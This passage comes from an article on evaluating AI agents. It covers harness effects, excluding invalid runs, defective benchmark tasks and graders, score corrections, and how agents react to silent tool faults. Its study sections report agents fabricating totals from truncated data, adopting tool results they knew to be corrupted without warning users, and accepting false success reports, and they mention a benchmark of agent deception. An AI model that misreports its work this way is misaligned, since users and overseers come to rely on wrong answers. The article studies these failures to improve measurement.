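Kimi averages 64.0% across the harnesses, Codex CLI averages 76.9% across the models, and the overall average is 81.8%. The predicted rate for the pair is therefore 64.0 + 76.9 − 81.8 = 59.1%, and the actual rate is 19.7 points lower. This residual depends on which models and harnesses are compared, and it can change sign with the task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests work over very long contexts, the same pair finished more often than predicted.

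A harness can also lower a model's score when every run finishes. On ClawMark, a benchmark of simulated office work, Kimi in Codex CLI had a Valid Completion Rate of 100% but an average score of 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode its rate was only 88%, but it scored 70.4. One possible cause was that Kimi sometimes stated a next step in its reasoning, then gave a reply with no tool call or visible text. This happened in 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and 40.5% of those in Pi CLI, where Kimi scored just as badly. But within each harness the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so these empty replies explain little of the difference between harnesses. Testing models in different harnesses can show that the pairing matters without showing what went wrong in any particular run.

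### A missing library filed as a code error

Large systems screen failures automatically, and the classifier they use can be wrong. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that design and train recommendation models. The system had been classifying a missing library, libjvm (part of the software that runs Java programs), as a code error. The mistake is understandable, because a missing library stops a training job much as a bug does. But someone has to fix a bug, whereas a run that lacked a library may succeed unchanged on a machine that has it.

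The system groups recurring failures by details such as the recorded reason and the exception. A repair agent then inspects examples and proposes a change to the component responsible. In this case, it changed the classifier to count the failure as an environment error eligible for retry. The system tested the patch by replaying archived cases through the old and new versions. These cases included the failures the patch was meant to correct, and controls with known answers to check whether it had broken correct decisions. The repair agent could not alter the evidence or the acceptance rules, and a person had to approve the change before it went into use.

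The patch did not install the library, and a retry on the same machine would presumably fail again. The controls also need to include errors in the agent's code that produce similar symptoms. Without them, a rule that attributed every missing library to the environment would pass the test, even though it would misclassify failures where the agent's code tried to use a library that does not exist.

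### The danger of excluding too much

When a team reclassifies a failure as an infrastructure problem, it stops counting that run and the score goes up. Kimi in Codex CLI solved 19 of its 180 SWE-bench attempts, or 10.6%. Only 71 of the attempts were valid completions, so dropping the rest could raise its score to as much as 26.8%. The effect was larger on AgentSkillOS, where MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged 36.4 points over all its runs. Its average on valid completions alone was 58.4 points higher, but those made up just over a third of the attempts. A run on AgentSkillOS can be invalid because the agent saved its file in the wrong place, so excluding invalid runs can also remove the agent's own mistakes.

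Excluding real crashes can inflate a score too, because crashes tend to happen in runs that were going badly. Suppose a model scores 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at the strictest setting, where infrastructure errors affect 5.8% of tasks. Dropping those tasks would raise the score to 53.1%. Yet when Anthropic tripled the agents' resources, which prevented most of the crashes, the success rate did not change measurably.

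An error in a log may come from the model itself rather than from an outside cause. According to Terminal-Bench, the errors that remain in version 4.0 are mostly refusals by the model and replies that exceeded the output limit. The overlong replies are partly due to settings, though, because the maintainers had not enabled a longer limit that might have helped one of the models.

Exclusion can also remove whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On the full set, its score could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved.

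### Rules for reporting

A team should write its exclusion criteria before it sees any scores, and apply them to successful runs as well as failed ones. If it looks for infrastructure faults only among the failures, it will remove the faulty runs it finds there but keep successes with the same faults. *Accelerate Bench* sets a good example. When an agent has more than three eligible runs on a task, it keeps the three that finished most recently, regardless of score.

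Repeating an invalid run is better than dropping it, because repeating it keeps the hard tasks in the sample. *Accelerate Bench* does not score an interrupted run and replaces it with a new run or a continuation. The replacement should have the same budget as the original, but this is hard to ensure. A continuation in *Accelerate Bench* gets a new eight-hour limit, and in an earlier set of 91 continuations, ten exceeded eight hours when the time before the interruption was included.

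Counts of invalid runs belong in the published results, sorted by cause. For eight agents in its first version, *Accelerate Bench* lists 768 scored runs alongside 215 that ended in API failures, 108 infrastructure cancellations, 18 infrastructure runtime errors, four indeterminate errors and four missing or faulty grader results. That is nearly one invalid run for every two scored, which a reader could not learn from the scores alone. If a team cannot repeat a run, it can publish two scores, one that counts the run as a failure and one that leaves it out.

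Resource limits should be reported next to the score, and a change to them should prompt new runs. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show when new runs are needed. A change to the agent's environment, including its memory or time limit, raises the first digit and requires everyone to rerun the tasks. A change to a grader raises the second digit, and old runs only need regrading.

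## Checking the task and its grader for defects

An agent can complete a task with every tool working and still score zero because the task or its grader is defective. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one whose grader passes all solutions that satisfy the instruction and fails all others. Benchmarks break this rule both by failing correct solutions and by passing incorrect ones. Wrongly failed solutions matter more as agents improve, because stronger agents make fewer real mistakes and defective tasks account for a larger share of their failures.

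### How a correct solution fails

Many coding benchmarks start from a bug that the developers of an open-source project have already fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the old code, and the grader runs the tests that the developers wrote for their fix. Those tests can depend on choices that the report doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, which their tests import. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so when an agent fixes the bug correctly but organizes the code differently, the tests stop with an import error before any of them run. In another task, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once. The task describes only one of them but the tests cover all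 three, so models often failed even though they made the requested fix.

Reference answers can also be wrong. In τ-bench, the agent has to follow a written company policy, but *PolicyBank* (2026) notes that some reference answers contradict that policy. An agent that follows the policy on those tasks gets a zero.

Some benchmark tasks are impossible when released, and others become impossible later. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of each, as well as a grader that rejected a valid answer. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, includes a task about the battery percentage, but the folder where its virtual machine should keep battery information is empty. In AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, an agent working on a question about places to eat got an error from the first search engine it tried and a CAPTCHA (a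 puzzle that blocks automated visitors) from the second. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then reviewed 138 of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for things the description did not specify. The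 remaining 5.1% had other defects.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be defective. A model that failed all 82 defective problems could then score at most 83.6%, which is close to the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because of their defects. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task never explicitly asks for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A test with a hidden requirement can therefore favour a model that saw the solution in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the defects and this contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

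In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgments, labelling 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, labelled 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, about five months after making it.

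### Repaired benchmarks

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two teams counted different things. In 247 of the 480 cases, the main defect was in the grading setup or the container, and most of those repairs changed only grading files, for example to run one package's tests instead of the whole project's. Another 21 were classed as "miscellaneous". The remaining 212 tasks are 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's figure, although the teams may not have picked the same tasks.

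One repair involved vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the folder name, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample", because the developers' code removed the ".app" ending. The team added a sentence about the ending to the instruction. No system had solved the task before, but all five systems they tried after the change did.

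The engineers on this project never changed a test to agree with an instruction, and they dropped tasks whose defect lay in the tests. Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. When repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarks as Software*) more often loosened the test to accept any correct solution, arguing that spelling out the grader's requirement gives the agent part of the answer. The better choice probably depends on whether the missing detail matters to the user. Pylint users don't care what an internal function is called, so a fair test would ignore the name. Readers of a list of applications may well care how the names look, so the instruction should mention it.

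Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the grader disagreed. In 12, a software package, website or other outside dependency had changed since release. The remaining defects were the tight resource limits mentioned earlier, and some tasks had more than one defect. Five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. On one of these, which asks for a single file that works in two programming languages, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone.

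The airline tasks in τ-bench needed even more changes. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the maintainers revised 29 of the 50 in a later release, τ³-bench, including all seven that the paper had independently identified as having more than one defensible answer. However, the paper criticizes the repairs. Two of the tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, and the maintainers allowed a workaround in one and forbade it in the other. They did this by adding instructions to the simulated user in each task without changing the clause, so new tasks that depend on it will have the same problem.

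Web and desktop benchmarks have corrected versions too, including WebArena Verified and OSWorld-Verified. Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, taking the OSWorld runs from OSWorld-Verified. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people, who couldn't see the models' labels, then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models had disagreed on.

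| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader rejected a valid result | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3 |

The total has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. Reviewers also differed widely. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, and one human group marked 20.2%. Without the screenshots, the models found fewer of the valid results that the grader had rejected. One found eight instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

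NVIDIA's figure for visual benchmarks is lower. In November 2026 the company released AutoFA, an open-source toolkit for finding out why models fail. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's post, reports that task or grader defects caused 8% of failures across four benchmarks that ask questions about images. On one of them, a set of questions about charts, wrong reference answers caused 11% of the failures. These benchmarks don't involve agents, so the 8% is at best a loose comparison for agent tasks.

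### How to validate a task

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) covers task validity, which is whether the task is well specified and solvable, and outcome validity, which is whether the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. Checking these once is not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to cheat its graders before release, but users filed more than 50 reports of task defects within months.

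The first check is to run the reference solution, the known-correct answer that comes with the task, in the same environment the agent will use. If it fails, something in the task, the environment or the grader is broken. This is an inexpensive way to catch drift, and Buchanan and colleagues relied on it because their lower-cost model auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted. The check is worth repeating, since a manual review of another benchmark collection found a grader that gave different verdicts on different occasions.

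A reference solution can pass even when the task or its tools have defects. In the quarterly sales task, the reference query and the stored answer match because both use gross sales. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports two unrepaired defects in the tools of τ²-bench, the version before τ³-bench. Replaying ten reference solutions changed no verdicts. One defect could not have changed them, because the reference run and the agent's run use the same faulty tool. The other appears only when an agent calls a tool on an inactive phone line, which no reference solution does.

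The next check is to run an empty solution, which should fail. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference solution passes and the empty solution fails on all 642 tasks. An empty solution is the easiest wrong answer to reject, so a careful team also tries wrong answers that look like real work. In one task about a cache, a store of recently used data, the tests covered only error handling, so a function that never returned stored data would have passed, as would one that never saved any. Dan and colleagues removed that task.

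Experts should then solve the tasks that agents failed, without looking at the reference solution. Dan and colleagues used this method to validate their repairs. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, wrote a solution from the edited instruction, and the edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A model's success is weaker evidence that an instruction is sufficient, because the model may remember the fix from training. Expert review takes a lot of time, though, and the project's 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks.

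It also helps to look for tasks that every strong model fails in the same way, because a "wrong" answer that several models give may be right. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had a model judge attribute each failure to the agent or the task. This flagged 39 tasks that they had missed when comparing the instructions with the tests and reference solutions. But models can also make the same mistake. In one coding task described by Barlark, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both assumed, without being told so, that a script could not use a negative position to change a character in a string. Both failed, and NVIDIA treated this as the models' mistake.

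Finally, whoever diagnoses the failure should read the grader's output as well as its score. If the log shows that a test ran and rejected a value, that is some evidence against the agent. An import error on a name that the task never mentioned, as in the pylint case, is evidence against the test. In 44 runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grader could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed, even though a correct fix could require editing that file. In another task, the grader skipped a test because the container lacked a program, then counted the skipped test as a failure.

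Language models can do much of the initial checking, but their flags need review. The automated workflow that Buchanan and colleagues built flagged 71.4% of the tasks that were in the repaired release, and 57.1% of its flags were for tasks in that release. Both figures probably overstate its accuracy, since the workflow had helped to choose the repairs. It did better on 34 tasks from another collection, where reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags, but it missed a wrong reference answer in a task from Lab-Bench. Hu, Shukla and Huang found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that weaker models tend to blame the task too often and construct plausible defences of the agent. Engineers also rejected many of the flags in SWE-Bench Pro, and left 45 tasks unchanged because the claimed defect wasn't there.

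### Correcting a score

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, with 350 passes and 150 failures, and an audit of the failures finds that 40 were on defective tasks. One correction removes those tasks:

350 / 460 = 76.1%

Another counts them as passes:

390 / 500 = 78.0%

If a model passes 350 of 500 tasks and 40 of its failures are on defective tasks, neither its raw score of 70.0% nor the 76.1% it gets when those 40 are removed is exactly right. Removing them amounts to assuming that the model would have passed 76.1% of them in working order. That may be too high, because defective tasks are often harder than average. Of the 28 that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 19 were rated hard. The removal is also one-sided, because the benchmark probably has other defective tasks that the model happened to pass, and these still count in its favour. If there were 20 of them, removing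 all 60 would give 330 / 440, or 75.0%. A second model would also fail a different set of defective tasks, so removing each model's own defective failures would score the two on different sets of tasks.

Crediting all 40 assumes that the model would have solved every one of them. A failed task can have both a defect and a mistake by the agent, as Zanoli and colleagues found in most of the failures they audited. After 28 Terminal-Bench tasks were repaired, their average pass rate rose from about 35% to about 48%. Agents still failed roughly half of their attempts, so full credit would have greatly overstated their performance. The pass rate rose on 17 tasks, fell on ten, and stayed the same on one.

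If the model would pass half of the 40 defective tasks once they were repaired, its score would be 370 / 500, or 74.0%. The only way to find out how many it would pass is to repair the tasks and run them again. A team that can't do this should report the original score, both corrections and the number of defective tasks, and should remove the same tasks for every model.

### Auditing the passes

All of these corrections leave wrongly passed runs alone. Let x be the number of defective failures that the model would pass after repair, and w the number of its passes that a sound grader would reject. The corrected score is then

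(350 + x − w) / 500.

If the grader wrongly fails 20 runs and wrongly passes 20 others, the errors cancel and the corrected score is still 70%. An audit that reads only failures can find the wrongly failed runs but never the wrongly passed ones, so its corrections almost always raise the score.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their 15.3% figure has this limit, because they sampled only failures. OpenAI's first audit had a similar limit, since it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. In the second audit, engineers checked whether the tests were strong enough to reject an incomplete fix. They chose weak tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

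Some evidence suggests that lenient graders are a larger problem than overly strict ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official graders of six benchmarks, in which a model read each grader's code and wrote solutions meant to expose errors in it. Most of the confirmed defects let wrong solutions pass, while the others rejected correct ones. The method may favour this result, because a wrong solution that passes is easier to construct than a correct one that fails. The team ran test solutions for 70 suspected defects, confirming 36 and refuting two. Another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their environment, and one failed to run.

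Repairing a task can also expose passes that the grader should not have given. In one Terminal-Bench task, which asked the agent to fix a document's layout, a broken build had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. To find such cases before a repair, a team can have reviewers check a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the verdicts. *TestJack* (2026) describes a more active method, in which one agent examines a passing run and writes new tests for requirements that the official tests don't cover. A second agent then decides which of the new tests are fair given the instruction.

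### How much rankings change

Defects matter more because they lower some agents' scores more than others'. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and most of the gains went to stronger agents. The two weakest combinations, which had scored below 40% on the old version, did slightly worse on the new one. This makes sense if most of the repaired tasks are hard, since an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little from their repair.

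The agents' ranking changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code moved up three. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-question benchmarks in which corrections also changed the ranking of methods.

Benchmark defects are most likely to change the ranking of models with similar scores. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the usual time limit, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired version of the benchmark than on the old one and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total barely changed.

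## When a tool returns a wrong result and the agent does not notice

A tool can return a wrong result even when the run finishes normally and both the task and the grader are sound. In the quarterly sales run, the query tool returned 100 of the 120 rows without a warning, and the agent reported $3.92 million. Researchers disagree about whether the agent also made an error by accepting the rows. A team's position on this determines whether it counts the run against the model.

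### Three answers

On one view, the tool alone is to blame because its fault came first. Agents call tools to learn things they don't know, so they would gain little from them if they had to doubt every result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, saying that adopting a wrong result does not by itself establish overreliance. Work on locating faults often also blames the tool, for practical reasons. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), software between an agent and its tools changes the content of a reply, and the aim is to find that injected fault, however carelessly the agent used the reply.

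Others blame the agent, because checking is part of its job. Real services go out of date, drop rows and contradict one another, and *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a competent agent should recognize unreliable output and recover from it. The best evidence for this view is that some agents cope much better than others with the same broken tools. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted tool results in 34 numerical tasks. Both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all the tasks when the results were clean, but with corrupted results GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68%. The harness and the tool faults were the same, so most of the gap probably comes from the models, though part of it may reflect which tools each model chose to call.

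On the third view, the answer depends on whether the agent could have detected the fault from the available evidence. This applies the evidence rule, which judges a step by what the agent knew at the time, to tool results. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, takes a similar approach to the related question of when a false report is deceptive. In one case, a user wants a monthly Amazon Prime subscription. The tool's reply labels the new membership monthly, but a warning mentions a yearly debit of $140, and the subscription history shows a yearly term. The benchmark uses the warning and the history as evidence against the agent. It does not treat trust in a corrupted reply as sufficient evidence of deception if the agent could not have known that the reply was corrupted.

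### Three wrong results

We can use the sales question to test the three views. Suppose one store's true net sales for March were $40,000, on gross sales of $60,000.

| What the tool returned | Total reported | Tool's fault came first | Checking is part of the job | Depends on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 rows, with the store's net sales as $50,000 and no other record of them | $4.83 million | Tool | Agent | Tool |
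| All 120 rows, with the store's net sales as $140,000 | $4.92 million | Tool | Agent | Tool, plus an agent error |
| 100 rows, which the agent counted as 40, 40 and 20 | $3.92 million | Tool | Agent | Tool, plus an agent error |

The agent could not have detected that the tool's $50,000 figure is wrong, because the figure looks ordinary and a second query would return it again. An agent cannot have a duty to make a check that would find nothing, so the view that the agent is at fault needs an exception here.

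The $140,000 figure is impossible because net sales cannot exceed gross sales. Blaming only the tool is also unsatisfying when the agent has counted 20 rows for a month that should have 40. A label that mentions only the tool would not distinguish this agent from one that queried the same broken tool, saw the same count and warned the user.

Blaming the agent except when the tool's fault was undetectable is close to judging the agent by the evidence. The two approaches still differ when the agent could have obtained evidence but never looked for it.

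### The agent that never looks

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, turned the evidence question into a measurement. An observation counts as valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the faulty result.
- It concerns the same item.
- It concerns the same state of that item, or the same request.
- The fault has not altered it.
- It is enough to contradict the faulty claim, given what the agent can know about the task and its tools.

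Let T_E be the step by which this evidence has fully entered the agent's context, and T_S the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. The agent had the evidence in time if

T_E < T_S.

One study injected four kinds of fault into τ-bench's simulated shop and airline and ran five models, for 1,191 faulted runs in total. It included a case only if ordinary tool calls could have exposed the fault before the agent used the wrong fact, so it doesn't cover faults the agent had no way to detect.

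One fault changed a trip's return date to one before the outbound flight. The same tool reply included the outbound date, so the agent always had the information to spot the contradiction. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs in the main analysis. On the evidence view, the agent made an error in each run.

Another fault blocked a change to a booking while the tool reported success. The agent could have discovered this by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, it treated the change as made. It had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

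A rule that blames agents for accepting a false report only when they had already seen evidence against it would favor agents that never check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false report in all 30 of its runs and never saw that the booking was unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking beforehand in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report once. The rule would count one error for Luna and none for DeepSeek.

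A fair rule for assigning blame has to hold the agent responsible for some of the checks it could have made, but not all of them, because an agent that recomputed every result would be slow and expensive. The case for requiring the agent to read back a booking is strong, because doing so takes one call and the user will act on the answer. A team could write down the required checks before testing, such as confirming every change the agent makes and comparing the number of rows with the number it expects.

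The interface also affects whether agents check. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and accepted the false report in all 115, up from 76. Whoever designed the tool's reply therefore shares responsibility for a missed check.

When a tool returns a wrong result and the agent does not notice, the tool is still the origin of the failure. The separate entry for whether the agent could have noticed needs three possible answers: the evidence was in view, one ordinary check would have revealed the error, or no check would have revealed it.

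### How often agents accept bad data

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) asked in *Tools Fail* whether models detect a tool's errors when the tool gives no warning. Researchers now study this mainly by fault injection, breaking a tool on purpose so that they know the true cause of any failure that follows.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested how agents respond to tool faults. They built 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a shell, and gave each task another route to the answer. They injected nine types of fault and ran four agents three times on each suitable pairing of task and fault, for 2,100 runs with faults. A model compared each final answer with the known truth and labeled it correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result) or fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or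 unsupported value).

Correct recovery ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. How agents failed depended more on the fault than on the model. The table gives the results for five of the nine faults, in percent.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, with no error | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
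| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one run, a truncated read returned half of a table's rows. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the answer was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent summed the rows it received correctly and erred only in saying that the total covered every row. Whether it deserves blame depends on whether anything in the run revealed that rows were missing, which the study did not score.

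A follow-up experiment varied only what the tool returned, keeping the affected tool and the fault's position fixed. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when the result was valid but empty, and 16.0% when the tool refused access. This makes it fairly clear that plausible content causes much of the fabrication.

When a fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulted call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts the bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, which suggests that written reasoning sometimes helps the agent catch a problem.

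The remedies tested worked least well on truncated data. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but on this partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. Another remedy used a second, stronger model to monitor the agent, along with code that checked whether the final answer's values appeared in the tool outputs. This cut fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% on partial data. The monitor started only after an error appeared, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. A sum computed from truncated data also tends to pass a check against the tool outputs, because it agrees with the rows the tool returned.

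Kraishan found the same gap between loud and silent faults in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. The silent faults changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Prompting agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%, although this was tested on only one pair of Claude models. Models with an extra reasoning phase noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one. This doesn't fit neatly with the benefit of reasoning that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford found, but they removed written reasoning from the same agents, whereas Kraishan compared different models.

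### Tasks that agents could still solve

Missing a fault matters less if the agent still reaches the right answer, so several benchmarks keep their tasks solvable despite the faults. Tian and colleagues built 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault, including outdated documentation, failed calls, changed output formats and conflicting sources. Reviewers and an automatic check confirmed that each task could still be solved, for example by retrying or using a second source. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks.

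They then tested five models on a sample of 200 tasks to find out why agents failed. The models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher with working tools than with faulty ones. When a model failed, a short hint describing the fault recovered 60% to 80% of that gap, while ten more rounds without a hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. So the agents' main difficulty was diagnosis, since they could often get around a fault once told what it was. This supports treating the failure as the agent's, at least in part. However, many of these faults produce an error message or an odd format, so the benchmark tests unreliable tools in general more than silent faults.

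*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. Agents can see only the tools that their searches return. In the harder settings, the environment replaces tools that the agent needs with lookalikes, but leaves at least one route to the answer open. A lookalike may return an explicit error, do a slightly different job, or silently return a useless value such as a refund status of "tuna". GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of tasks when no tools were replaced and 11.36% in the worst setting.

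Silent faults account for only part of that fall. GPT-5.4 still solved around 30% when one route remained, but only 11.36% when that route was the longest, so much of the difficulty was in finding a long detour. When Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time and changed only how the replacements behaved, silent failures gave the lowest accuracy of the three types for all four models. Agents also tried to reuse values from unreliable tools slightly more often with silent failures (12.0% of call attempts) than with explicit errors (9.7%). On the evidence view, an agent that passes on "tuna" as a refund status has made an error, because that status is impossible.

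Tao and Yin kept the source data intact and changed only what the tool reported. In their example, Store B had the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the tool attributed that amount to Store A. The agent could always read the original rows, and the numerical tables had at most 12. Across 118 tasks and three harnesses, success fell by 26 to 39 points. Trying again often helped if the corruption happened only once, but if it recurred, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. An extra tool call is therefore weak evidence of diligence if it goes through the same broken tool.

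Agents fared much better in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, which started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The study replaced one important tool output in each run and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 runs, 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, mostly without mentioning the conflict. However, the study used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, and later unaltered results can correct an early wrong one. When an agent recovers without mentioning the conflict, the user also does not learn that the tool is broken.

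### Trusting tools too much and too little

A model's own knowledge can also be evidence that a tool's result is wrong. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models corrupted results from web search, document summaries written by a second model, and code execution. On questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts, the models switched to a plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time with search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. Impossible values misled the models less often, but search agents still adopted an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of runs.

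Some agents noticed the problem but used the wrong result anyway. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the code runs in which they adopted a corrupted result, and stated the correct value in 64% to 73% of them. Across search and code execution, the agents' answers warned the user in only 4.2% of the runs that adopted corrupted content. It is hard to blame the tool alone when the agent had noticed the conflict.

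An agent can make the opposite error and ignore a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool that returned a value contradicting what the model had probably learned in training, and a correct response had to use the returned value. The other 250 needed no tool. The best model, Grok-4.3, used its tools properly on 86.33% of the 750 tasks.

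| Model | Used the result properly (%) | Never made a valid call (%) | Ignored the result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 |

In the remaining tasks, the model used the tool but added invented details. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the tool's result in less than 6% of tasks, and every model except the smallest Llama skipped the call more often than it ignored the result. A fixed rule and two model judges assigned these labels by majority vote. They agreed only moderately on whether a model had ignored a result (kappa 0.53), so the small differences between models mean little.

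The two benchmarks reward opposite behaviour in what may look to the model like the same situation, where it remembers one value and the tool returns another. Yang and colleagues count taking the tool's value as overreliance, while Soni counts it as correct. No fixed policy of trusting memory or tools can do well on both, so the agent needs some further reason to prefer one value.

Whether an agent should trust its memory over a search result depends partly on how quickly the fact changes. A remembered share price is probably out of date, but the first animal to orbit the Earth will always be Laika. Agents take some account of this, since they adopted corrupted search results more often for fast-changing facts. Yet several of the 14 models, all of which knew about Laika, switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results. In Soni's tests, models ignored correct results most often in finance,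 where many remembered values go out of date quickly.

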